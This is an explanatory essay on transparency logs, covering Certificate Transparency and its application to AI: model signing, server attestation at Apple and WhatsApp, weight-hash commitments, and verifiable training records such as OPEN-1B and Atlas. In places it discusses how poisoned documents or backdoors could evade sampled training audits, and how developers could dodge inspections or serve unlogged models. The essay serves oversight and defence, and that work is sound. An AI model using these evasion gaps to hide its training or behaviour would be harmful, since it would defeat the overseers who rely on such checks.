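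The checks may also not be independent in a broad attack. If a government blocks access to Google's reporting server, the checks stop for all 300,000 people at once, and p falls to zero however large n is. Stark and Thompson acknowledged this risk. The first version of Chrome's auditing did not resend blocked reports, but they planned to add that feature.

Raising p would help the single victim only if Chrome raised it by a lot. Chrome would have to check half of all certificates to have an even chance of catching one use, and Google would then learn far more about everyone's browsing. DeBlasio said Lehmkuhl's finding ruled out a higher rate under the current scheme.

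A possible solution is private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique for looking up a database entry without revealing which one. Lehmkuhl suggested using it to check popular domains much more often, because the technique is more efficient on a smaller database. That might protect most page loads against targeted attacks, but the owners of small sites would gain little. DeBlasio was interested in the technique but had not found a version that Chrome could use.

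### Requiring SCTs from separate operators

The main protection for a single victim is the rule that SCTs must come from at least two operators, because an attacker then needs every log that signed an SCT for x to misreport its contents. The rule does not reduce users' privacy.

However, the attacker can choose which logs to use, and needs only the two weakest. Some CAs, including DigiCert and Let's Encrypt, also run logs. If one of them turned dishonest, it could supply both the false certificate and one of the SCTs, and would need only one other log to cooperate.

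Chrome's old requirement for an SCT from a Google log was stricter in this respect, because nobody could hide a certificate from Chrome users without Google's help. Ristić (2022), in *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy*, explains that the requirement dated from when there were few log operators, and that SCT auditing let Chrome drop it. Given DeBlasio's later assessment, auditing was a good replacement against widespread attacks but a poor one against targeted ones.

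Attackers may still be more reluctant to take over a log than a CA. Dahlberg and colleagues point out that there are far fewer logs than CAs, and that Chrome has removed some logs for honest mistakes.

### Witnesses

Gossip and sampling are meant to detect a split view after somebody has been deceived, while witnesses are meant to stop the victim from accepting the second tree. A witness is an independent party that remembers the last tree head it signed for each log. When a log produces a new tree head, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs only if the proof is valid. Users reject any tree head that too few witnesses have signed.

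In the eight-entry example, a witness that has signed the public root will refuse to sign the victim's root. The operator might therefore try to show each tree to a different group of witnesses. Suppose there are M witnesses and users require signatures from N of them. Two conflicting tree heads need 2N signatures in total, so at least 2N − M witnesses must sign both. An honest witness never does this:

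```
dishonest witnesses needed = 2N − M

8 of 15 required:     16 − 15 = 1
12 of 15 required:    24 − 15 = 9
```

Requiring signatures from 8 of 15 witnesses prevents the operator from showing different trees to different people if every witness is honest, but a single dishonest witness can break this protection. Requiring 12 is much safer, but then the log cannot publish a usable tree head if four witnesses are offline. Monitors must also require the same number of signatures, because otherwise the operator could show them a tree that no witness had signed.

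Witnesses don't reduce users' privacy, since they communicate only with logs. They also protect a victim who is cut off from honest parties, because their signatures arrive with the tree head and the victim's software can verify them offline. Sigsum, a logging system for signed checksums, is designed to withstand attacks on isolated victims. Its documentation cites the break-in at DigiCert's CT2 log as a case where such an attack might have been possible.

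Witnesses do not read the entries. They would sign a tree containing x as long as everyone saw the same tree, so Google would still have to find x in it.

By late 2026, witnesses were in use mainly outside the web's certificate system. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes a witness network built by TrustFabric, a team at Google. The network began with software called OmniWitness, which covered logs for programs written in Go, for Android and for device firmware. The team then gave custodians around the world 15 small devices running open-source witness software. Sigstore, a project for signing software, announced in *Rekor v2 GA* that it would build witnessing into its log.

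The 15 devices are not fully independent of one another, because their hardware and software come from one team. TrustFabric acknowledges this and wants other organisations to run their own witnesses. Its online witnesses are still test machines, though transparency.dev says it is preparing one for production.

Browsers cannot require witnesses' signatures on today's CT logs without other changes, because a witness signs a tree head and a browser normally receives only SCTs. The website would have to send an inclusion proof and a signed tree head along with its certificate, which is roughly how Merkle Tree Certificates work.

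### Merkle Tree Certificates

Browser makers are adopting Merkle Tree Certificates mainly because of quantum computers. Someone with a powerful enough quantum computer could work out private keys from the types of public keys now in use, though hashes would remain safe. They could then forge a log's signature as well as a CA's, so two conflicting signed tree heads would no longer prove that the log had misbehaved.

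Signatures that resist quantum computers already exist, but they are large. transparency.dev's *TrustFabric and Post-Quantum* gives the sizes for ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of the main standard. A signature takes up 2,420 bytes instead of 64, and a public key 1,312 bytes instead of 32. An ordinary certificate contains the site's public key, the CA's signature and at least two SCTs:

```
today:    32 + 3 × 64      =   224 bytes
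ML-DSA:   1,312 + 3 × 2,420 = 8,572 bytes
```

The rest of the data needed to set up a connection would bring the total to more than 10 kilobytes. Tech Times' *Post-Quantum TLS Certificates* (2026) reports that this would break about 5% of connections on real networks.

With Merkle Tree Certificates, a CA adds each certificate's contents to its own log and periodically signs the tree root that covers the whole batch, instead of signing each certificate separately. Other organisations, called cosigners, check that the new tree extends the old one and also sign it. The website receives the certificate's contents, an inclusion proof and the signatures on the tree.

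A website can use a standalone certificate, which includes the signatures, or a landmark-relative certificate, which omits them. The signatures can be omitted because the browser already has certain tree roots, called landmarks, from its maker. The website then sends only the contents and an inclusion proof made of small hashes.

Such a certificate must be in a tree, because it contains the proof of its own inclusion. Google (2026) says it is impossible to issue one without including it in a public tree, but whether the tree is public depends on the cosigners, because a dishonest CA can make a second tree as easily as a dishonest log operator can.

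*Welcome to mtcs@, and what we hope MTCs will look like* (DeBlasio, 2026) sets out Chrome's plan to prevent this. A standalone certificate will need signatures from the CA and from a mirror run by a different organisation. A mirror acts as a witness and also publishes a copy of the CA's entries, so if an honest mirror signs a tree containing x, Google can see x. Chrome will expect CAs to run mirrors for one another, at least at first, because few organisations have had a reason to run CT logs.

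A dishonest CA would therefore need one dishonest mirror, and could choose the weakest on Chrome's list. Under the current rules, a CA that doesn't run a log needs two dishonest log operators. For such a CA, Chrome's plan requires fewer conspirators than CT does, although DeBlasio describes the level of transparency as similar and says the details are not final. Apple's policy calls for three cosignatures, according to Ivezic's *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI* (2026).

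For landmark-relative certificates, Google's servers will check that mirrors hold a CA's entries before sending out the CA's landmarks. A CA and a mirror could not use these certificates to deceive Chrome users unless Google also accepted a false landmark. Users will have to trust Google to check properly and to send everyone the same landmarks, but this adds little risk because they already trust Google to write the browser.

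The new certificates will also expire sooner, which limits how long an attacker can use a forgery. Chrome plans a maximum of 47 days and strongly encourages seven. But the evidence of a forgery may also disappear sooner. Clements (2026), in *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store*, asks operators in the test phase to keep entries available for at least 14 days after a certificate expires. If the same minimum applied in production, the entry for a seven-day certificate could be gone three weeks after issue unless a monitor had saved it. Fina issued a certificate for 1.1.1.1 in May 2025, and nobody publicly reported it for three months.

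### Where the rollout stood in December 2026

Merkle Tree Certificates were still in testing at the end of 2026. Chrome and Cloudflare had tried them on real traffic, but only in the landmark-relative form, without outside witnesses or mirrors, according to Chrome's slides on transparency.dev. The experiment could measure connection speed but did not test protection against split views. In May, Chrome announced a test environment that would require a mirror's signature, with applications opening in July.

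Let's Encrypt chose the design in June. Zorz (2026) reports in *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027* that Cloudflare is setting up a CA to issue these certificates from early 2027 and has applied to four root programs. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) said on 3 December that tests between different companies' systems were under way and that CAs should have the certificates available very early in 2027. It also said that most other major browsers had announced support.

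## Public logs of released AI models and of the software that serves them

Engineers have applied the idea behind Certificate Transparency to AI models in two ways. Publishers who let people download a model can sign it and record the signature in a public log. Companies that run a model on their own servers can log the server software, so that a user's device can refuse to send data to a machine running anything else. Apple's devices and WhatsApp already do this. But a computer will normally load a downloaded model even if no one has signed it.

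### What can go wrong with a downloaded model

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, numbers set during training that determine how it behaves. Many developers publish their weights on model hubs, websites such as Hugging Face and Kaggle where anyone can download them. A model usually comes with a description called a model card, but Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues write in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) that nothing stops the publisher from lying in it.

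Even if a model's publisher is honest, someone else may alter the files before they reach the user. Researchers found 1,681 leaked access tokens for the model hub Hugging Face, which strangers could have used to upload malicious models under the owners' names. Some account holders can change hundreds of models. A dishonest employee at the hub could also replace a model's files, perhaps for only one user.

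### Signing a model with Sigstore

Meiklejohn's team adapted Sigstore, the software-signing project, to AI models and released the result as an open-source library. In older signing systems, a publisher has to keep a private key safe for years. Sigstore makes a new key for each signature:

1. The publisher logs in to an account with a provider such as Google or Microsoft and receives a token confirming the login.
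2. The publisher's computer creates a key pair. It sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, and proves that it holds the private key.
3. Fulcio issues a certificate linking the public key to the account. The certificate typically lasts only ten minutes, so Sigstore needs no system for revoking it.
4. The computer hashes the model, signs the hash, and sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's public log.
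5. Rekor adds the entry and returns an inclusion proof. The publisher no longer needs the private key.

The publisher uploads the signature, certificate and inclusion proof alongside the model. A user's software then hashes the downloaded files, verifies the signature and checks that the proof leads to the log's signed root, all of which it can do offline.

The user therefore gets better evidence that an entry was logged than a browser does, because an SCT is only a promise to add one. However, a Sigstore signature relies on one log, whose operator could show a victim a split view. Chrome requires SCTs from two operators. Sigstore plans to add witnesses to address the weakness of relying on one log.

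### The cost of hashing

The library splits large files into pieces of 1 GB by default, hashes each piece, and then hashes the list of results:

```
file hash = H( H(C1) || H(C2) || ... || H(Cn) )
```

C1 to Cn are the pieces and H is the hash function. If a model consists of many files, the library takes them in alphabetical order, so the publisher and the user get the same result.

Meiklejohn and colleagues timed the process on three machines. The largest had 128 virtual processors and 240 GB of memory, and gave these averages:

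| Model | Size | Hashing | Hashing and signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 14 GB | 0.88 s | 1.36 s |
| Gemma 7B | 48 GB | 1.73 s | 2.23 s |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 262 GB | 157 s | 158 s |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2,276 GB | 1,941 s | 1,941 s |

Mixtral is about five times the size of Gemma 7B but took 90 times as long to hash. The operating system can keep a small model in memory after first reading it, but has to read a model larger than the memory from the disk. On the same machine, hashing a single 1 TB file took 800 seconds, which added 19% to the 4,151 seconds spent saving it.

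The signature itself took about half a second, mostly waiting for Rekor. Verification added about 6 milliseconds, not counting the hashing, which the user has to repeat. Checking Llama 3.1 405B would take about 32 minutes on the same machine, compared with about five hours to download it at one gigabit per second.

### What the signature proves

The scheme addresses attackers who upload a tampered version of a model or break into the hub that distributes it. If someone at the hub changes even one weight, the hash changes and the signature no longer matches. An attacker who has also taken over the publisher's signing account can produce a valid signature, but this leaves an entry in the log under the publisher's name. As with certificates, the entry helps only if the publisher reads the log, because outsiders usually can't tell which releases are genuine.

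Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that a hub could confirm publishers' identities itself, so that signing happens automatically on upload. This would be convenient but would weaken the protection. A thief with a publisher's hub login might get a valid signature for whatever they upload, and a dishonest hub could confirm a false identity. Users' checks would pass in both cases, and only a publisher reading the log would discover the fraud.

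Signatures also do little against impostors who publish under a name similar to a well-known organisation's, as has happened on Hugging Face. An impostor can sign with their own account, so users have to know which account to expect.

A valid signature does not show how a model behaves or how its developer trained it. The team proposes a separate method for committing to training data. It also warns that such measures could become a "check-box exercise" that gives a false sense of transparency.

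### Optional signatures

This design does not force computers to reject unsigned models. An attacker who replaces a model on a hub can also delete its signature. The user then sees an unsigned model, like most models on Hugging Face.

Hugging Face let publishers sign their uploads with keys they managed themselves, but fewer than 2% of its models used the feature. The Python Package Index, which distributes Python software, dropped a similar option because few developers used it and many of the signatures could not be verified. Maven Central, which distributes Java software, requires signatures for publication.

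Meiklejohn and colleagues want model hubs to act first, because the tools for running models are still changing quickly. In 2025 they were working with Kaggle to build signing into its hub. A hub could sign models by default, which would spare publishers the work, and it could verify each signature and display a "verified" label. But most CAs began logging only when Chrome was about to penalise them, and a label on a web page is a much weaker incentive than a browser's refusal to connect.

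### How Apple's devices check a server

People who use a model on a company's servers never receive its files, so they cannot hash them. They also have to trust the company with their data, because the server must read a request to answer it.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. In *Private Cloud Compute*, the 2024 post introducing the system, Apple promises that the servers delete each request after answering it and that even its own administrators cannot read the request. Ordinary privacy policies make similar promises, but with PCC the user's device checks which software the server is running before sending anything.

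The check depends on attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about the software running on it. Each PCC server contains a Secure Enclave, a separate processor that holds private keys and prevents anyone from copying them out. The server computes hashes of its software, called measurements, and runs only code that Apple has signed. The attestation contains these measurements and is tied to a public key whose matching private key stays in the server.

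The device first checks a certificate that Apple issued for the server's hardware. It then compares the measurements with the software releases in a public log. If they match, the device encrypts the request so that only servers that passed the check can read it.

The attestation must include the public key. *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Mortensen, 2025) explains that otherwise a server could send an acceptable description of its software and then give the device a different machine's key to encrypt the request with. Mortensen runs a company that sells a similar service.

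If Apple secretly installed software on a server to save users' requests, the server's measurements would match no release in the log, and devices would not send it anything it could read. This refusal is the closest equivalent in AI to a browser's rejection of an unlogged certificate. Apple could add the software to the log, but then researchers could find it there.

Apple also makes it hard for someone who has broken into one server to steer a chosen victim's requests to it. Requests pass through another company's relay, which hides the user's IP address, and carry tokens that show the device is authorized without identifying its owner.

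### What outsiders can inspect

Apple publishes the compiled software for every production release, but may do so up to 90 days after the release enters the log. Until then, people can be using software that outsiders can identify by its hash but not examine.

Researchers can also run a release in a virtual machine on a Mac with at least 16 GB of memory, according to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. They can modify the software, send it test requests and check that the log is consistent. Apple provides the source code of some important components. It pays up to $1 million for serious flaws, and up to $100,000 for finding a way to run code on a server without including it in the attestation.

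Reading this log takes far more skill than reading a certificate log. Google can tell at once that it did not order a certificate for google.com, but a malicious software release would look like any other until somebody worked out what it did. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apple's compiled programs lack the labels that would make them easier to study. Outsiders also cannot compile the source code and confirm that it produces the same program, because Apple does not publish all of it and does not offer reproducible builds.

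Dittmar's team reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices and confirmed that it uses the PCC protocol and validates the servers' attestations. The team then tested the live service. Each device has a long-term token showing that it may use PCC, and Apple's published source code checks the signature on this token. When the team replaced the signature with zeros, the server still responded. Tokens meant for a single use worked between two and five times.

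These faults did not expose anyone's requests. The long-term token is meant to help Apple deal with abuse, and an attacker would still have needed a valid one-time token. But Dittmar and colleagues concluded that the signature check existed and had apparently not been switched on. A log of software releases might not reveal this, because the same program can run with the check on or off.

*The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) argues more generally that attestation can establish exactly which program is running, but not whether that program obeys a privacy policy. Apple's log makes it harder to replace a release silently, but it does not by itself prove how every program, setting or model treats private data.

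### Whether Apple's log covers the weights

Apple promised to log the measurements of "all code" running on Private Cloud Compute (PCC). It says the models have the same protection against tampering as the code, but it did not explicitly promise to log or publish the models' weights. The virtual machine for researchers comes with demonstration models.

Settings and data can also reach a server separately from its main software. Apple's security guide has a chapter on settings that Apple can change while a server is running and "cloud-distributed assets" that help control its behaviour. The chapter is listed in a revised contents page recorded by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' documents.

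Outsiders can therefore learn much more about the software around the model than about the model itself. Dittmar's team ran experiments between December 2025 and early March 2026 and found that PCC used the same model in all of them, despite the announcement of a new one in January. A published hash of the weights in use would let anyone see, without running experiments, when the model changed.

For privacy, the software matters more than the weights, because the model computes an answer from a request and the surrounding programs determine whether that request is stored or sent elsewhere. But someone checking whether Apple has changed the model's political slant, for example, would learn little from the software.

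### Trust in the hardware

Someone who obtained the key that a genuine server uses to sign attestations could attest to approved software while running something else. Mortensen gives the hypothetical example of a manufacturer setting the key to the same trivial value on every machine. eMudhra's private key of 4 shows that even companies that specialize in keys make such mistakes.

Apple photographs the components of each server in high resolution before sealing it, and checks the machine again when it reaches the data centre. An outside observer monitors the process. The accounting firm Ernst & Young examined Apple's controls for setting up the servers between May 2025 and April 2026, according to Apple's *SOC 3* (2026). These checks cover the hardware, which a software log cannot do, but users have to rely on the auditor, as Symantec relied on auditors to check its partners.

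In June 2026, Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, which use Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only record of every Google machine used for PCC. For components that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation relies on keys from at least two independent vendors, so one vendor's mistake alone should not cause a device to accept a false attestation. Apple still approves all the software. It planned to phase in the full protections over a preview period that summer.

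### WhatsApp's log of hidden models

WhatsApp's Private Processing, which can summarise unread messages or suggest replies, logs its models. According to Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026), the company submits hashes of the server software, the models and their system prompts to a log run by Cloudflare. System prompts are standing instructions that a model receives with each request. Meta keeps the models and prompts themselves private.

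Private Processing enforces logging at two points. A server loads a model only after verifying Cloudflare's signature on the model's hash. WhatsApp then checks the server's attestation, which includes these signatures, and refuses to connect if one is missing, has expired or covers software or a model that Meta has revoked. Software releases expire after some weeks and models after some months, so Meta cannot keep using an old version indefinitely.

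| | Apple's PCC | WhatsApp's Private Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Who publishes the log | Apple | Cloudflare |
| Form of the log | Merkle tree | Signed list without a Merkle tree |
| Who can inspect the server software | Anyone | Researchers whom Meta considers eligible |
| Model weights | Protected against tampering; no explicit promise to log them | Hash in the log; weights private |
| What happens to unlogged software | Devices do not encrypt requests to it | WhatsApp refuses to connect |

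An independent log operator helps because Meta cannot add an entry without Cloudflare's signature. But WhatsApp relies on that signature much as a browser relies on an SCT, and it needs only one. If Cloudflare signed a hash and left it off the public list, WhatsApp would accept the software and researchers would not know about it. The log also has no Merkle tree to provide consistency proofs, so readers would have to save the entries and compare them to detect changes.

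An outside security review, Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), found several weaknesses in the attestation. Nothing guaranteed that an attestation was recent, so someone might have reused an old one. Attestations also were not tied to Meta's own machines, so an attacker might have used a genuine AMD server in a private laboratory, where there are more ways to tamper with the hardware. Meta seems to have dealt with both problems. According to the 2026 white paper, WhatsApp sends a random number that the server must include in its signed reply, and the log now covers the identities of authorised machines.

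Trail of Bits also found that outsiders could not reproduce the server images, and that the servers stored models as pickle files. Pickle is a Python format that can run code when someone opens the file. Meta says the items it keeps private contain no code, but a pickle file could contain code, and researchers who see only its hash could not check. If Meta still uses pickle for private models, it should switch to a format that holds only numbers.

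Even with a safe format, a hash of private weights reveals very little. Changing one weight changes the whole hash, so a reader cannot tell a small correction from a different model. The log shows when Meta added a model, and anyone who later obtains the weights can check whether they are the ones Meta registered.

### Other private AI services

Google offers a similar service called Private AI Compute. The security firm NCC Group (2025) reviewed the service, including the matching of its software to a transparency log. NCC Group had also assessed WhatsApp's system, and its *Public Report* (2025) describes Cloudflare's log as holding server images and hashes of prompts.

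The company Tinfoil lists the hash of each model's weights in a public file and commits its release measurements to an append-only log. Tinfoil's *Attestation Architecture* explains that a processor measures the software it loads when a machine starts, but the weights are loaded from disk afterwards. Tinfoil therefore packages the weights in a read-only form that its attestation can cover.

More companies may follow. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a forum post, puts the probability that OpenAI and Anthropic will both launch such services by mid-2027 at about 70%. It points out that this kind of hardware can also protect a company's weights from theft. This protection would give companies a reason to adopt attestation even if their customers never asked for it.

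### Publishing the hash of a closed model

Most customers of closed models, whose weights the company keeps secret, have no attestation to check. The company can change the model behind a product name without telling them. A safety report may describe tests of one version while customers use another.

One proposal is for the company to publish a hash of the weights in a log on the day it releases a model, and a new one whenever the weights change:

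```
published value = SHA-256(weights)
```

The hash commits the company to those weights but keeps them secret, because nobody could guess billions of numbers and check them against the hash. A system prompt might be short enough to guess, so the company should add a secret random number to it before hashing. The log matters because the company could later replace a hash that it posted only on its own website.

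The company could include the same hash in its safety report. If it ran the tests on hardware with attestation, the hardware could sign the full transcripts along with the hash. The signature would give readers evidence that the company had not left out embarrassing results from that run, but they would not know whether the company had run other tests elsewhere.

A customer who receives only answers cannot compute the hash of the model that produced them. Attestation can link the answers to that hash while the model is in use. A zero-knowledge proof could also show that the committed weights produced a given answer, without revealing the weights, but such proofs take far more computing than producing the answer. Otherwise, the check has to wait until somebody can see the weights.

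### Escrow and later disclosure

In an escrow arrangement, the company deposits the weights with a third party and agrees in advance when to release them. For example, they might be released once freely available models are at least as capable in every area the company considers dangerous. Anyone could then hash the released file and compare the result with the log. They could also rerun old prompts and check whether the model returned the answers customers had saved.

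Repeating a model's old answers exactly is hard. Models often choose words partly at random, so the test needs the original random numbers and settings as well as the weights. Small rounding differences between chips can also change an answer. A company that wanted to allow such tests would have to design its service for them from the start.

Escrow creates another copy for thieves to steal, and disclosure may come years after any harm. The company could instead keep the file and prove at intervals that it still has it. Suppose it divides the weights into blocks, builds a Merkle tree over them and publishes the root. An auditor picks blocks at random, and the company must produce each one with its inclusion proof. If the company has lost 1% of the blocks, the chance that 500 independent checks all miss the loss is:

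```
0.99^500 = 0.0066, or about 0.7%
```

This simple version shows the auditor some of the weights. More elaborate methods, called proofs of retrievability, can avoid that.

All these schemes share a weakness at registration, because a company could publish the hash of a file full of zeros, store that file and pass every check. Somebody has to confirm that the registered file is the model customers are using, which requires giving an auditor access or running the service on hardware with attestation.

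A published hash also does not stop a company from serving an unregistered model. Customers' software could require an attested, logged hash, as WhatsApp does, but a company that writes the app for its own chatbot would be enforcing the rule on itself. Chrome could impose logging on CAs because Google controlled the browser and site owners could buy certificates from other CAs. A business that depends on one company's model is less free to refuse it.

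## Public records of AI training runs

A hash in a public log can establish which model a company released, but not how the company made it. Buyers and regulators may want to know whether the training data included pirated books, or whether someone planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. Nobody can reliably tell either from the model's weights, so several groups have tried to create a trustworthy record of the training.

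Storage is not an obstacle to logging AI training runs publicly. In each training step, the computer runs a batch of data through the model, calculates how to change each weight to reduce the errors, and makes the changes. One small model from 2026 took 80,957 steps to train. At its usual pace, the Tuscolo certificate log could record a hash for each step in about an hour.

A training record is harder to verify than an entry in a certificate log because it describes something that happened outside the log. A certificate log entry contains the CA's own signature on the certificate's contents, so it shows exactly what the CA signed. A company's statement that it trained a model on certain data may already be false when it is logged, and the log will preserve it as it would a true statement.

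The most direct way to check a training record is to repeat the run and compare the weights, but this is difficult for large runs. They take weeks or months on hundreds or thousands of specialised chips, and a repeat would cost about as much as the original. The company would also have to hand over data and methods that it treats as secrets. Even with these, the repeat would probably produce different weights.

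### Why the same training gives different weights

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits:

```
(1000 + 4) + 4  =  1000 + 4  =  1000
1000 + (4 + 4)  =  1000 + 8  =  1010
```

In the first line, 1004 rounds down to 1000 both times. In the second, 1008 rounds up to 1010.

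Most AI training runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which split a long sum into thousands of parts and add them in parallel. Different GPU models split the sum differently, so the resulting weights differ slightly, and the next training step starts from those weights. Aguirre and Millet (2024) warn in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* that publishing the code and data therefore does not prove that a model was trained with them. An honest developer may be unable to reproduce its own weights, so a mismatch is poor evidence of cheating.

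### The 2023 proposal for chip inspections

An early answer came from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which set out a system for governments that want to enforce limits on large training runs. It was a design with several unsolved problems, and much of the later work builds on it:

1. At random moments, the built-in software of each AI chip briefly stops the chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The developer stores the copy, and the chip keeps a hash of it.
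2. The developer keeps a training transcript, which contains the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights, called checkpoints.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and read the hashes. For each one, the developer has to produce the matching weights and a transcript that would have led to them.
4. Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that a developer cannot keep some of them out of the sample.

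The snapshots have to come at random times because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each one. The inspectors have to see the chips because an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's security, though this usually causes damage that an inspector would notice.

Inspectors need to find only one chip from a forbidden run, so their odds follow the same formula as Chrome's chance of catching a forged certificate by sampling. Suppose a company owns 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and the forbidden run takes about 10^25 arithmetic operations. The run would occupy about 3,800 chips for 30 days. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of those 3,800 will have saved at least one. They make up about 3.6% of the company's chips, so 63 random inspections a month give a 90% chance of finding one:

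```
1 − 0.964^63 = 0.90
```

Only snapshots taken after the run has passed the legal limit count as evidence, so the calculation assumes that the run continues past the limit for as long as it took to reach it. Shavit estimated that monitoring 10 million chips worldwide for runs of this size would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

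Inspectors would still have to check the transcripts without repeating whole runs. Shavit drew on proof-of-learning, a 2021 method in which a verifier repeats short stretches of training between checkpoints and tolerates small differences. Later in 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed proof-of-training-data, in which a transcript is meant to convince a verifier that particular data and settings produced a model. Meiklejohn and colleagues point out that this requires giving the verifier the entire training dataset. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) argue that such checks give only probable answers and could miss a backdoor, because an attacker can plant one with a few documents.

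### OPEN-1B

Donaghy's team at the company Gensyn removed the rounding differences instead of tolerating them. In September 2026, Gensyn released OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights. The team trained it on 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words), using 48 H100 chips for about a month. They published the final weights, the dataset, the training code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. They also released a program that lets anyone repeat a step and compare the hashes.

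A repeat gives exactly the same bits on different kinds of hardware, including Nvidia GPUs, Macs and ordinary processors. To achieve this, the team had to remove each source of variation:

| Source of variation | What OPEN-1B does |
|---|---|
| Chips add long sums in different orders | Uses one fixed order everywhere |
| Some chips round once when computing a × b + c, others twice | Always rounds twice |
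| Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero | Does the same on all hardware |
| Each chip has its own random number generator | Computes each random number from a fixed seed and its position in the sequence |
| The order of the documents changes with the number of machines | Derives the order from the seed and the list of files |

During training, each of the 48 chips handled part of every batch, and the cluster combined their results in a fixed pattern. The audit program does the work of the 48 chips one after another on a single machine, combines the results in the same pattern and updates the weights. If the hash matches, the published data for that step produced the published change. If Gensyn had added an undisclosed document to the step, the weights would have been different and the hashes would not match.

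### The cost of a full audit

Repeating a single step takes little compute. At the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured on a machine with eight H100s, one H100 would need about 15 minutes for a typical step. To check a step between two checkpoints, an auditor would presumably first have to replay the steps since the earlier checkpoint, which could take about a day.

Repeating all 80,957 steps on one H100 would take nearly two and a half years, about two-thirds of the chip time Gensyn used for the original run. Gensyn therefore wants many people to check different steps and pool their results, which divides the work among them without reducing the total.

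If the volunteers cover only part of the run, small changes are likely to escape them. Suppose they repeat a random 1% of the steps:

| Steps with undisclosed data | Chance that auditors repeat at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99.3% |

Training on a secret collection of books would affect many steps, so auditors would probably notice it. A backdoor is harder to catch because an attacker could fit a few hundred poisoned documents into a single step, which in OPEN-1B typically covers about 3,500 documents of average length. However, one step may not be enough for the model to learn the trigger.

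Even a complete audit does not assess the contents of the training data. If the published dataset contains a poisoned web page, every step will still replay perfectly, and someone has to find that page among 332 million documents. The auditors also depend on Gensyn's RepOps, the proprietary software library that makes the arithmetic reproducible. A hidden fault in the library could affect the original run and the audit in the same way, so an independent version would make the check more convincing.

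Reproducible training also took about five times as long as training with standard software on the same machines, and nearly seven times as long when it included hashing every step, as the actual run did. Partly for this reason, the team trained OPEN-1B on a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and it scores lower on average in the team's tests (25.4 against 31.9).

OPEN-1B is tiny compared with the leading models. Training it took about 4 × 10^21 operations, using the common rule of thumb of six operations per weight for each token. By Shavit's figures, GPT-3, a model from 2020, took about 80 times as many. The forbidden run in the inspection example would take more than 2,500 times as many as OPEN-1B. A fivefold slowdown would stretch a three-month run to 15 months, which a company with competitors is unlikely to accept voluntarily. The audit covers only pretraining,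 the first long phase, and not the further training that turns a model into a commercial product.

### Atlas

Gensyn could make OPEN-1B auditable because it was willing to publish everything. A company that wants to keep its data secret could instead have its hardware sign a statement of how the model was trained. AICert, which Aguirre and Millet described in 2024, did this with a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in most servers. The chip recorded hashes of the machine's software and linked the training inputs to the resulting weights. AICert worked only for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. It required training data that was publicly available online, and no outside auditor had tested it.

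*Atlas*, a 2025 paper by Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller of Intel, extends the idea to every stage of development, from preparing the data to deploying the model. Each stage runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. A separate program hashes every file that enters or leaves the stage. When the stage ends, it produces an attestation containing those hashes and a description of the software and settings, signed with a key from the protected environment.

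Each attestation also contains the hash of the one before it:

```
T1 = signed( raw text      →  cleaned text )
T2 = signed( cleaned text  →  weights,       hash of T1 )
T3 = signed( weights       →  test results,  hash of T2 )
```

Someone who starts with the test results can follow the chain back to the raw text. If the developer later replaces T1, the new version's hash won't match the one in T2. The chain also shows whether a contractor skipped a stage or did the stages out of order. The attestations go into a log that is adapted from Sigstore's Rekor and rejects any attestation without valid signatures.

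Spoczynski and colleagues report that Atlas added less than 8% to training time in all their tests, mostly to produce the records. That is far less than OPEN-1B's slowdown, but the tests were preliminary and involved fine-tuning small models. The protected environment also covered only the main processor and not the GPUs, which do nearly all the arithmetic in a large run. The 8% figure is therefore weak evidence of how much attestation would slow a leading company's training. Newer GPUs have protected modes, but Atlas did not yet use them, and the team left training across many protected machines for future work.

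Atlas assumes that the log's operator is honest. Without witnesses, a dishonest operator could show a regulator one chain and a customer another.

The chain is also weak at its start, because a developer could do part of the training outside Atlas and then enter the result as an existing model to be fine-tuned. Every later attestation would be correct, but the chain would begin with weights of unknown origin. A careful verifier should reject such a chain, but this would also exclude many models from honest developers who built on weights that somebody else trained without keeping records.

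### A training platform that signs its own records

AIBoMGen, a prototype from Ghent University, relies on the company or agency that runs the training platform rather than on protected hardware. Users upload a dataset, a model and some settings, but cannot run their own code. The platform trains the model, hashes all the files and signs a list of what went into the model. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) report in *AIBoMGen* that the system reliably detected unauthorised changes to the files and that recording added almost nothing to the running time.

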